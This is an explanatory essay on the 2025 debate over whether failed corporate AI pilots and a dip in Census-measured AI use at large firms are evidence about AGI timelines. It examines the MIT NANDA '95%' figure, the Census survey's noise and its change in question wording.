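# Failed corporate AI pilots and slow business adoption as evidence about when AGI will arrive

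## What was claimed in 2025, and the terms needed to judge it

Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produces text, computer code or images on request. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work people are paid for, at about human level. In the second half of 2025, people arguing about when AGI will exist began citing figures on how companies use generative AI as evidence.

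The best-known figure, from a report that carried MIT's name, was that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. A few weeks later, a US Census Bureau survey seemed to show AI use falling among large firms. Some commentators concluded that AGI was further away than AI developers had been telling the public. Others answered that companies are slow to adopt any technology, so their slow adoption of AI is not evidence that AGI is far away.

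Neither source was about AGI. Getting from a stalled software trial to a date for AGI takes several steps, and each can fail separately.

### August to December 2025

Optimism about AGI had begun to fade before either figure circulated. In January, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in April Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it would arrive within three to five years. Then in early August OpenAI released GPT-5, and many people who had expected a breakthrough saw a modest improvement. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by late August Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

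On 18 August, Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Her source was *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), dated July. It came from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab that designs protocols for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision).

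Many who repeated the figure had probably not read the report. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) says that it was not publicly available anywhere when the story spread, and that the link led to a form asking for personal details. But the economist Servaas Storm (2025) writes in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* that NANDA replaced an open link with the form, and he links to a copy archived on 18 August.

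Technology shares fell that week after the MIT figure and a remark by Altman about a bubble, though Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, thought traders were looking for an excuse to sell. On 19 August, Schmidt called the arrival date of AGI uncertain in a newspaper article he co-wrote. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (the kind of model behind ChatGPT), blamed the fall in the markets mainly on GPT-5. "GPT-5 was sold, basically, as AGI, and it just isn't," he told Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*. The company pilots were therefore only one part of that month's disappointment.

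The Census figures reached a wide audience on 7 September through *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, a short post with a chart by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Fortune (2025) picked it up within days. Wilkins, in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*, saw "signs of a major slowdown". Arpit Gupta, a finance professor at New York University, shared the chart and, according to ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*, thought that trillions in AI capital spending "should probably be reconsidered". That conclusion is about investment, as was much of the commentary that autumn, and it could be right or wrong whatever one thinks about AGI.

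Storm went further in his working paper of 23 September, which presented the 95% figure and Slok's chart alongside the claim that scaling (using ever more chips and data centres) will not lead to AGI. His technical case rests on GPT-5's errors and several research papers about the limits of language models. He presents the business figures as further signs of the same failure.

After another Census release on 20 November, The Economist called demand for the technology "surprisingly flimsy". On 2 December the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that firms were not using AI more widely because the models could not yet do enough. He held that view before the MIT report came out, having published an essay titled "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner" on 2 June. On 15 December MIT Technology Review gave the episode a name in the title of an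 article, *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (2025).

### How a company takes on an AI tool

Suppose a manufacturer's legal staff spend days each month reading supplier contracts, and the company wants software to help. The first stage is evaluation, in which the company looks at what is on sale, sits through demonstrations and asks where its data will go. It rejects most products at this stage. One chief information officer told Challapally and colleagues that he had seen dozens of demonstrations that year and found perhaps one or two useful.

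The company then runs a pilot, a limited trial before it decides whether to adopt the tool fully. Five lawyers might try the tool on old contracts for three months. If the company likes the result, it moves the tool into production, meaning regular use in its real operations. Production takes much more work than a pilot. Engineers have to connect the tool to the company's document store, somebody has to decide who can see what and who is responsible for mistakes, and the other forty lawyers have to change how they work.

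After that, the company can look for a measurable return, which is a gain it can show in its profit-and-loss account or in a productivity figure it tracks. A tool can be popular and in daily use without producing one. A procurement executive at a large pharmaceutical company asked Challapally and colleagues how she could justify a tool to her chief executive if it makes her team faster but neither raises revenue nor cuts a cost that anyone measures. Scientists might get their equipment sooner, she said, but that affects profit only very indirectly.

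All of this takes time, especially in large firms. In the NANDA research, the best-performing mid-sized companies reported taking about 90 days to go from pilot to full implementation, while companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue took nine months or longer. At that pace, a large firm that began a pilot in January 2025 would not have reached full implementation by the time the NANDA researchers stopped collecting data in June.

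These stages apply to custom tools, which are AI systems that a company builds or buys for one particular task. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can skip nearly all of them. An employee can open an account and start using it the same day, with no evaluation, no pilot, and quite possibly no company record of it. Figures for custom tools and assistants can therefore move in opposite directions, and it is easy to make the mistake of quoting one as if it covered both.

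### Ability, use and the date of AGI

**Capability** means what a model can do when someone sets it up and uses it well, whether or not anyone does. For example, a corporate lawyer in the NANDA interviews kept using ChatGPT for drafting because it gave her better results than the specialised contract tool her firm had spent $50,000 on. The tool's vendor claimed to be using the same underlying technology. If that was true, both products had the same capability, and the specialised tool made worse use of it.

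**Diffusion** is the spread of a technology through firms and households until it is in ordinary use. Contactless payment, for example, spread from a few large shops to cafés and market stalls. Statisticians measure diffusion with an adoption rate, the share of firms or workers that report using the technology. This rate depends heavily on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares surveys of firms, individual workers and senior leaders and shows that their adoption rates differ widely.

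**Deployment lag** is the time between a system being able to do a job and firms using it for that job. If a program can sort and enter supplier invoices as accurately as a clerk by March, and an accounts department starts using it the following February, after a security review, a contract negotiation and the end of the financial year, the lag is eleven months, even if the program has not improved in that time.

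**AGI** is harder to define, because people use the term differently. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Peter Voss, who helped to popularise the term in the early 2000s, describes a system that could reliably learn to perform any cognitive task a competent human can. Patel defines it as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. An AGI would be like a new employee who could join the legal department this year, accounts the next and procurement after that, and learn each job well enough to do it unsupervised, whereas a program that only drafts excellent emails falls far short.

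All these definitions concern what a system can do, so an AGI that no company had yet bought would still be an AGI. Figures on business use are therefore evidence about when AGI will arrive only to the extent that they indicate what AI systems can do.

An **AGI timeline** is a forecast of when AGI will exist, and a careful one spreads probability over many years. A builder might similarly give a house a one in ten chance of being ready by spring, an even chance by autumn, and a real chance of taking two years more. Schmidt's "three to five years" gives only a short range. In December 2025, Patel expected AGI "in the next decade or two". New evidence shifts some probability earlier or later but rarely proves a timeline wrong, so it is more useful to ask how much it shifts the forecast.

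### The inference, step by step

With these terms in place, the sceptical argument of 2025 looks like this:

1. Company pilots show no return, and adoption is flat or falling.
2. So today's AI systems are of little use to firms.
3. So the systems lack important abilities.
4. So AGI is further away than people thought.

Hardly anyone stated the whole argument in this form. Slok stopped at the adoption figures, The Economist stopped at weak demand, and Patel started from the models' limited usefulness and argued from there to AGI. Setting out every step lets readers ask what each one depends on.

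The opening claim about pilots and adoption depends on how both were measured. It holds if the companies counted actually ran pilots and gave them enough time to produce a return, if the survey question covers the ways people use AI, and if the firms that answered resemble the rest. The claim also combines two separate facts, whether companies use AI and whether they get a return from it, since a company may use a tool every day without getting one.

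Anyone who concludes that the systems are of little use is assuming that a real benefit would have shown up where people looked. The procurement executive's problem applies here, since a company can't rule out a gain it never measured. They are also assuming that the benefits employees get from their own ChatGPT accounts are either small or visible in the company's figures.

People disagreed most about the inference from little use to missing abilities, which holds only if the systems themselves are what is holding firms back. Pilots may instead have failed because nobody had authority to change the procedure, the staff did not want the tool, or the data sat in a system that the tool could not reach. A fair test would be to imagine a much more able system going through the same evaluation, pilot and committees. Missing abilities explain the failure if that system would have succeeded, but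 not if it would have stalled in the same place.

The NANDA report's explanation for the failed pilots can be read as blaming the AI tools or the organisations using them. It blamed a "learning gap", by which it mostly meant that AI tools do not retain feedback or adapt to their users. This supports the inference that the pilots failed because AI lacks certain abilities. Kahn, summarising the report for Fortune, described a gap in what people and organisations understood about using the tools, which undercuts that inference. Estrada's article included both, describing a gap "for both tools and organizations".

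Missing abilities put AGI further away only if AGI requires them and they will be slow to arrive. If a contract tool cannot open the company's document store, an engineer may fix that in a week. But a tool that repeats a mistake after a lawyer has corrected it lacks an ability that any general replacement for a lawyer would need. The lawyer with the $50,000 tool made this complaint about ChatGPT. The time needed to build such an ability depends on research and can't be learned from the pilots.

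"Further away" also has to mean further than some earlier forecast. Someone who in July 2025 already expected AGI around 2045 had presumably assumed that many buyers of that year's AI tools would be disappointed, so learning that they were should hardly change that person's forecast. Someone who had expected AGI by 2027 would find the disappointment harder to reconcile with their forecast.

### What adoption might have to do with timelines

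Beneath the argument about particular figures lies a disagreement about what kind of evidence adoption is.

Slow adoption could be a sign that AI lacks abilities firms need. On this view, firms are reasonable judges of what helps them, so if they do not use a tool, the most likely reason is that it cannot do the work. Patel holds a strong form of this view and calls talk of slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities".

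Companies may simply have been slow to put AI to good use. Kahn concluded from the NANDA report that the problem was how companies were using the technology. If that fully explains the slow adoption, they would have been slow with a far better system too, at least for a while. Adoption in 2025 would then look much the same whether AGI was three years off or thirty, and a forecaster should learn almost nothing from it.

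Adoption could also affect when AGI arrives, because sales help pay for research. Storm reports that the big technology companies put about $750 billion into data centres over 2024 and 2025, and he describes an American AI industry built on the premise that AGI is near. In August 2025, Marcus roughly guessed that the whole sector was earning about $25 billion a year. If customers do not buy enough and investors lose patience, developers will have less computing power to train and test new models, and AGI may come later even if nothing is wrong with existing models. Total revenue matters more here than the number of failed pilots, because a developer may have enough other paying customers. Investors may also keep funding developers for some years in the hope of future customers.

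Adoption can be slow for more than one reason at once. A bank may reject a tool because it makes too many errors, while a hospital spends a year on the paperwork for a tool that works. In both cases, the developer sees no sale in 2025.

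## How the "95% of AI pilots fail" figure was produced

The 95% figure comes from a 26-page report by Challapally and colleagues, who use it inconsistently to count different things. In one sentence they write that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return" on generative AI. In others, the successful 5% are pilots that bring in millions, custom tools that reach production, or large companies that have built AI into their work at scale.

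### The interviews, the survey and the public projects

Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They also reviewed more than 300 publicly announced corporate AI projects. In the interviews, they asked executives how many generative AI pilots their company had launched since January 2024, how many of those it now used at scale, and whether any deployment had produced a measurable return.

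The authors did not publish a tally of the answers or explain how they chose the 52 organisations or the 300 projects. They warn that companies willing to discuss their difficulties with AI may be more experimental or more cautious than others. The sample could therefore make AI look better or worse than it was, and nobody outside the project can tell which.

Some of the numbers are less reliable than they look. The researchers asked executives to divide a hypothetical $100 between departments to estimate how companies split their AI budgets. They put the share for sales and marketing at about 70% in one sentence and about 50% in several others. Estrada then wrote in Fortune that more than half of generative AI budgets went to sales and marketing tools, without mentioning that the estimate came from a hypothetical exercise.

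### From 60% to 5%

The 5% comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI tool:

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots (such as ChatGPT) | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

For every 100 organisations, the second row shows 60 that looked into a custom tool, 20 that ran a pilot, and five that ended up with a tool that counted as a success. Of the other 95, 15 ran a pilot without success and 80 never ran one. Those 80 include 40 that never looked into a custom tool. The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 5 out of 20, or a quarter.

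Challapally and colleagues never mention that quarter. Below the chart, they report a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". Estrada quoted the phrase, and her headline about failing pilots is a fair paraphrase of it. Within days, Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) identified this chart as the study's closest thing to a count of failures, but could not derive 95% from it. Wiblin later devoted a podcast episode to the figure, 80,000 Hours' *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026), recorded in February and released in April. His main complaint is that the figure uses the wrong denominator, and he blames both the journalists and the study's authors for this.

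The right denominator depends on the question. Dividing by all 100 organisations shows how common successful custom tools were in early 2025 (5%), while dividing by the 20 that ran a pilot shows how often a trial worked out (25%). There is also a case for dividing by the 60 that investigated the tools (about 8%), since 40 of them did not go on to a pilot, and some of those presumably thought the products on sale were poor.

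None of these figures is the success rate of pilots, because the chart counts organisations. Suppose ten companies ran six pilots each, and three of the companies had one success each. Then 30% of the companies succeeded, but only three of the 60 pilots did, which is 5%. Estrada's headline could therefore be true, although the chart doesn't show it. The researchers asked executives for these counts of pilots and successes, but write that they lack precise data on the number of projects. Wiblin goes beyond the chart in the optimistic direction when he says that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit".

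The authors also write that tools developed with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If those are success rates, the overall rate must lie between them, which is above a quarter and far above 5%. Perhaps "deployment" here means only that a company switched the tool on. But in a table on the same page, the authors label almost the same two numbers as shares of all deployments, which would mean that two-thirds of deployed tools came from partnerships. Estrada wrote that in-house tools succeed "only one-third as often" as bought ones, but the authors had claimed half as often.

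### What counted as a success

In a note to the chart, Challapally and colleagues define a successful custom tool as one that users or executives said had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both. They do not specify how large the effect must be or how long it must last. They describe the figures as "directionally accurate" and warn that they come from individual interviews, not official company reporting, and that organisations may have defined success differently.

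To count as a success under this test, a tool must have a large effect, but little proof of that effect is needed. If a tool saves an accounts department two hours a week and the finance director doesn't think that is worth mentioning, it counts as a failure. So does any tool that has only just covered its costs. But if a manager at another company says a tool has transformed her team's output, it can count as a success even if nobody has checked the accounts for the effect. Wiblin calls the bar "insanely high", which is true of the size of the effect but not of the proof required.

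The harshest early criticism concerned the jump from this test to "zero return". Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the document several times in the week the story broke and could not find where the claim came from. In his LinkedIn post *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025), he pointed out that a tool can miss the "marked and sustained" standard and still produce some return. He also noted that the interviews included a question about measurable returns. If 95% of the executives had reported none, he argued, the report would surely have included that result, and even that would not have been proof. He asked NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

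Werbach still thought there were good reasons to wonder whether generative AI was earning enough to justify the money going into it. Although the report had not shown that most deployments fail, he did not think this meant that they succeed.

### The six-month question

Wiblin says that a project had to show a marked and sustained effect within six months, and that this is very little time for business software. He is roughly right, but he has combined two definitions of success. The one in the note to the chart sets no time limit. The six months come from the methods appendix, where Challapally and colleagues also define success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and add that they measured return on investment "6 months post-pilot". The six months therefore started when the pilot ended, so a project with a three-month pilot had nine months in all.

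*The GenAI Divide* acknowledges in the same appendix that a six-month observation period may be too short for complex systems and so understate success. A large company on the nine-month schedule the report found would still have been installing the tool when its return was measured.

The study's dates also pose a problem. To measure returns six months after a pilot, before the research ended in June 2025, the researchers needed pilots that had ended by December 2024, or by July 2024 for companies interviewed in January. Either they left out most of the recent pilots or they did not apply the six-month rule to every case, and they do not explain which. If they did apply it, their successes and failures involve tools that companies tested on AI models from 2024 or earlier. Wiblin also makes this point, which matters for any argument about AGI because the models on sale had changed by the time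 people were quoting the figure.

### The chatbots missing from the headline

General chatbots did much better in the chart. Half of the organisations had piloted one and 40% had implemented one, so about four in five pilots led to use, compared with a quarter for custom tools. (The paper gives about 83% for chatbots, perhaps calculated from unrounded figures.) Some of this gap may come from measuring chatbots by their use and custom tools by their results. The "marked and sustained" test applies only to custom tools. The paper gives no test for chatbots, and elsewhere it describes the 40% simply as organisations reporting deployment.

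Personal use was even more common. Challapally and colleagues write that workers at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. One employee's report could presumably be enough to count a company in the 90%. In the accompanying chart, though, they label the same 90% as the share of employees who use the tools regularly, which is a much stronger claim. Wiblin also makes both claims, referring to staff at over 90% of companies in the episode and to over 90% of staff in his written summary.

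The authors discount all this use because, they argue, chatbots mainly raise individual productivity and do little for profit and loss. Wiblin replies that a company whose staff each get more done can sell more or hire fewer people, as long as its managers are competent. That isn't guaranteed. If a lawyer drafts a contract in half the time and it then waits three weeks for a signature, the company gains very little. Even so, the authors are inconsistent, because they let a custom tool count as a success for raising productivity alone but don't let a chatbot do so.

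The claim that "95% of organisations are getting zero return" is hard to reconcile with the authors' own evidence. Forty per cent of the organisations had implemented a chatbot, so the claim can be true only if nearly all of them got nothing from it. Yet the authors report that business users described consistently positive experiences with such tools, and that employees' private use often gives a better return than official projects do.

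### How uncertain the 5% is

The authors do not say how many organisations the 5% is a share of. They attribute the chart to individual interviews, so the base is most likely the 52 organisations where they held those interviews. Five per cent of 52 is 2.6, so the finding probably rests on two or three companies. Two would be about 4% and three about 6%, but the authors may well have rounded, since every figure in the chart is a multiple of five.

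With so few cases, luck matters a great deal. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, a range of true rates with which the observed count is reasonably compatible. If a share *p* of *n* organisations succeeded, the interval runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% level of confidence. (That 95% has nothing to do with the 95% of failures.) Here are the results for the likeliest base, and for a more generous one in which all 153 survey answers count as well:

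| Assumed base | Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 organisations interviewed | 3 | 6% | 2% to 16% |
| The 10 of those that ran pilots | 3 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 205 interviews and survey answers | 10 | 5% | 3% to 9% |
| The 41 of those that ran pilots | 10 | 24% | 14% to 39% |

On the most likely base, the true success rate among organisations that ran pilots could be about one in nine or well over half. The corrected figure is therefore no more reliable than the one it replaces, and claiming now that 75% of pilots fail would be a similar mistake. Wiblin thinks the 5% could easily be three times higher or lower, which is close to the range in the first row.

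Challapally and colleagues write that they calculated confidence intervals "where applicable" by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing many new samples at random from their own data and measuring how much the result varies, but they do not report the intervals. Any such calculation, including the one above, assumes that the organisations were drawn at random from all companies. These organisations were not, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table suggests.

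The intervals also limit what the critics can claim. Even at the upper bound in the first row, 16% of organisations had a successful custom tool, so about five in six did not. If the sample was not badly skewed, it looks sound to conclude that custom AI tools with a marked effect were rare in early 2025 and that far more companies were using a general chatbot.

Wiblin finds a one-in-four success rate impressive, considering how weak the models of 2024 were. But the researchers did not ask the same companies how their pilots of other software had gone, so their data cannot show whether AI did worse. A sceptic about AGI would need that comparison, or something like it, before treating the failures as evidence of a problem with AI in particular.

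### The authors' own interest

Challapally and colleagues attribute the failures to a "learning gap", and so advise companies to buy AI agents that remember and adapt. They name NANDA's own protocol among the frameworks that will decide which suppliers succeed, and say that the time to act is running out. Wiblin found that the report's four authors are an MIT professor and a postdoctoral fellow who both work on agent frameworks, a Microsoft product manager who works on agents, and the founder of a start-up developing them. He objects that they did not declare a conflict of interest.

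NANDA's name is on the cover, so readers could see the connection. However, there was little independent checking. The only named reviewer, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of the four authors.

The authors' commercial interest is more reason to distrust their diagnosis and recommended solution than the 95% figure. People who sell a new kind of AI tool gain if buyers think the existing kind has failed, but they gain nothing if buyers give up on AI altogether. Wiblin accepts that the authors probably believe in what they are building and may be right about it. Still, it is odd that AI sceptics relied so heavily on a document that ends by predicting a worldwide web of AI agents doing business with one another.

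None of the four authors seems to have answered these criticisms in public. Werbach filled in NANDA's request form and got no reply. In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, who runs media relations at MIT, confirmed in writing that MIT investigators had taken part, and described the report as unpublished work that had not been peer-reviewed. The report calls its findings preliminary on its second page. The authors' best defence is that they included many warnings, but none appears beside the sentence about zero return, which is the one people repeated.

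### How the figure spread

Estrada published her article at 6:54 on a Monday morning, New York time. She wrote that the researchers had conducted 150 interviews with leaders and surveyed 350 employees. That is roughly three times as many interviews and twice as many survey responses as in the report. She had spoken to Challapally for the article, but she does not explain where the larger numbers came from. Other outlets copied them, according to Wiblin, and Fortune's online version still had them in June 2026. She also changed the test of success, writing that about 5% of pilots achieve "rapid revenue acceleration", which would exclude a tool meant only to cut costs.

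Reporters could get the correct numbers quickly. The next day, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) gave the correct sample sizes, explained the steps from 60% to 5%, and directed readers to a copy of the report on GitHub. The report was therefore easier to find than Wiblin suggests, though Werbach only found it attached to someone else's LinkedIn post.

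The wording also kept changing. A second article in Fortune (2025), also from 19 August, led with employees' private use of chatbots and restated the main finding as 95% of organisations reporting no effect on profit and loss from their formal AI investments. The word "formal" makes the claim more precise, because it excludes the chatbots that staff were using on their own accounts. But the cruder version about failing pilots lasted. Wiblin lists Forbes, Axios, The Hill and Harvard Business Review among those that repeated it, and thinks the MIT name was the main reason it spread. Werbach attributes its spread to confirmation bias, since AI sceptics had been looking for evidence and thought they had found it.

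People then cited the fall in technology shares that week as proof that the figure mattered. Wiblin says at one point that the figure contributed to the fall and at another that it "moved the Nasdaq", an American stock index with many technology companies in it. The first claim is plausible. Kahn, writing in Fortune, thought investors had misread both the MIT report, which did not indict AI as a whole, and Altman's remark about a bubble, which was not about the listed companies they owned.

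The report, Altman's remark and the disappointment with GPT-5, which Marcus blamed most, all came within a few weeks, so share prices alone don't show how much each contributed to the sell-off. Separating their effects would require matching trades to the minute each piece of news reached investors, which none of these writers tried to do. The sell-off is decent evidence that investors were nervous about AI in August 2025, but it adds no evidence about AI pilots beyond what two or three companies out of 52 had told the researchers that spring.

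## Why measured AI use at large firms appeared to fall in 2025

The reported fall in AI use at large firms came from a much bigger and better documented survey than the one behind the 95% figure. The US Census Bureau runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a short questionnaire about sales, hiring and prices, and added questions on AI in autumn 2023. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year from nearly all private employers outside farming. It divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks.

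The survey is voluntary, and most firms don't respond. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), puts the response rate at around 10% for the winter of 2025–26. Even so, about 117,000 businesses replied over one full round of the six panels, hundreds of times more than the NANDA researchers reached.

Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Its examples included machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition, so a firm could answer yes because it had an old telephone system that recognises speech. A firm whose accountants used ChatGPT all day could still answer no if it didn't count accounting as part of producing goods or services.

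### Different figures from one survey

Torsten Slok of Apollo plotted the answers by firm size, averaging the latest six surveys, and pointed to a decline among companies with more than 250 employees. He gave the values only in his chart, but Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies* put them at roughly 13.5% in June 2025 and about 12% at the end of August. Firms with 50 to 249 employees also reported less AI use, a decline that Tech.co's *US Census Bureau* described as more modest.

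In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp, a payments company that publishes a rival index, gives 9% as the highest rate the old question produced, but that figure covers firms of all sizes. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* gave 11%, down by a percentage point, after weighting each firm by its number of employees. Wilkins, in *The Number of People Using AI at Work Is Suddenly Falling*, then incorrectly reported the 11% as the rate at large companies.

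An earlier reading for large firms comes from the SBA Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025), a press release from a federal office that represents small businesses. Together the figures look like this:

| Rate | Which firms | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 250 or more employees | about March 2025 | SBA Office of Advocacy |
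| 13.5% | more than 250 employees, six-survey average | June 2025 | Tom's Hardware |
| 12% | more than 250 employees, six-survey average | end of August 2025 | Tom's Hardware |
| 8.8% | fewer than 250 employees | September 2025 | SBA Office of Advocacy |
| 9% | all firms | highest under the old question | Ramp |
| 11% | all firms, weighted by employees | autumn 2025 | The Economist |

The Economist's 11% figure for AI use would be reasonably consistent with rates of 12% at firms with at least 250 employees and 9% at the rest. In the Federal Reserve note on AI adoption, Allen reports that these larger firms make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56.2% of the jobs. Weighting the two rates by employment would give 0.562 × 12 + 0.438 × 9, or 10.7%.

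The same arithmetic explains most of the decline The Economist reported. A fall of 1.5 points among large firms, with no change anywhere else, lowers the employment-weighted rate by 0.8 points. The Economist's decline is therefore largely the same dip Slok reported, and citing both as separate signs of weak demand counts one set of answers twice. Pixel Envy's blog post *A Questionable A.I. Plateau* also objected that the decline was the magazine's own estimate and not one the Bureau had published.

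### Could the fall be noise?

Few of the firms that reply to the Bureau's surveys are large. In late 2025 the Bureau received about 20,000 responses to each survey, by Allen's count, and only 2.2% of them, or about 440, came from firms with 250 or more employees. Tom's Hardware told its readers that the data should be fairly reliable because the sample was 1.2 million, but with so few replies from large firms, chance could still affect the results for that group.

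The standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) when a share *p* of *n* surveyed firms use AI. For 440 firms and a rate near 13%, it is 1.6 percentage points, so one survey could easily show 13.5% and the next 12% with no change in how many large firms use AI.

Slok's averaging was a sensible response to this problem. Six surveys cover each of the six panels once and bring the number of large firms to about 2,600, which cuts the standard error to 0.65 points. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 0.9 points if they share no surveys. The fall of 1.5 points is 1.6 times that, and chance alone would produce a change at least as large, in either direction, about one time in ten. If the June and August averages shared two surveys, the chance would be closer to one in twenty. These estimates are rough because they ignore the Bureau's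 weighting of the replies, which adds noise, and the overlap in firms between the two periods, which reduces it.

Slok also had data for several size groups, and the press measured the decline in one of them from its highest point. With several noisy lines to search, a drop this big from a peak will turn up much more often than one time in ten. But the neighbouring size groups fell too, and their replies come from different firms, so chance is less likely to have pushed all of them down at once.

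Averaging can also make a fall appear after its cause has passed. Suppose three spring surveys happened to show 15% and every later one showed 12%. A six-survey average that included all three spring surveys would be 13.5%. It would then fall to 12% over the summer as they dropped out, even though the individual results had not changed since the spring.

The Bureau also replaced its entire sample on 14 July 2025, in the middle of the decline. By its calendar, the latest survey Slok could have used closed on 24 August, so his final average combined three surveys of the old sample with three of the new one. Some of the decline may be a difference between the two sets of firms. The Bureau adjusts for uneven response, but its adjustment puts every business with 20 or more employees in one size class. If the new sample brought in more replies from firms with 300 staff and fewer from firms with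 30,000, the adjustment would not correct for that. The new sample cannot explain the whole decline, because Tom's Hardware dates its start to June, before any of the new firms had answered.

The question's wording is unlikely to have caused the decline, since the Bureau asked the same question in June and in August. An increase in "do not know" answers could have lowered the measured rate of AI use, because the Bureau includes these respondents in the total when it calculates its percentages. About 10% of respondents gave this answer in late 2025. To produce the whole decline, however, the share among large firms would have had to double to about 20%.

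A small real decline and no decline are therefore both plausible. Other sources support a pause in growth better than a fall. The Economist cites Ramp's spending data, in which AI use rose to 40% of firms in early 2025 and then levelled off. It also cites the best independent evidence for a real drop, a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. But in the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of individuals that Allen uses, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose by almost ten percentage points in the year to November 2025, growing fastest in the last quarter.

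### A yearly rise and a summer dip

Allen calculates that the Census rate of AI use among all firms grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. He also finds that growth slowed in the second quarter, and both findings are consistent with Slok's chart.

The overall rate counts every firm equally, and about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. Large firms make up only 0.9% of the total, so a 1.5-point fall among them lowers the overall rate by just over 0.01 points. The overall rate instead follows smaller firms almost exactly. Meanwhile, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, use among firms with fewer than 250 employees rose from 6.3% to 8.8% in about six months.

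The two findings also cover different periods. If the March figure in the table is comparable with Slok's averages, large firms were using AI slightly more at the end of August than in the spring, even after the dip. Over a longer period, growth sped up from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024, according to *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, in which the writer Dror Poleg fitted two straight lines to the old series. He calls the result exploratory because he used the data to choose the date of the change.

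Adoption was "flat or falling" for at most one summer, and only among the larger firms. The 68% rise is also easy to overstate, because it started from a very low base and about nine in ten firms were still not reporting any AI use when it ended.

### The question changed in November

The Bureau had meanwhile found that its question confused people. Ramp quotes a Census document on the interviews that led to the change. Some respondents did not think of their business as producing goods or services and assumed the question was not meant for them. Others answered no but later in the interview described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

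Since November 2025 the Bureau has asked about AI use "in any of its business functions". The rate for all firms then jumped from about 10% to about 18%. Almost all of the increase must come from the new wording, since firms did not double their use of AI in a few weeks.

Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 doesn't make them comparable with the new ones, because the effect of the new wording differs too much between industries. Allen reports that the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A government shutdown also stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, so three rounds of data are missing from just before the switch. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, writes that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because it meant starting again and losing track of growth since 2023.

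Kharazian welcomed the new wording. In response to the objection that it picks up weaker uses of AI, he says that a huge share of American work happens in the back office. He has an interest in the matter, since his company's index competes with the official one, but he is right that this work was missing. A survey that leaves out accounting, hiring and sales misses much of the work that matters to a forecast of AGI.

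The omission seems to have been worst at large firms. Under the old wording, firms with fewer than 250 employees all had similar rates of AI use and only the largest firms stood out, according to the figure descriptions in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*. Under the new wording, use rises much more clearly with size. By the spring of 2026, about 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, roughly three times the rate on Slok's chart, while the rate for all firms had only doubled. Some of that increase is real growth, but the larger rise at large firms suggests that the old question missed most of their AI use, so the 2025 dip, if it was real, concerned a minority of it.

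### What happened in 2026

The think tank EIG reports a starting rate of 17.3% for all firms on the new question in November 2025. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate between 17% and 20% from December to early May. The increase over those months was statistically significant only for firms with 20 or more employees.

Growth then picked up. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), an analysis of the Census data by a healthcare consultancy, puts the rate at 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October. That is higher than the roughly 22% that firms' predictions the previous winter had implied for the autumn.

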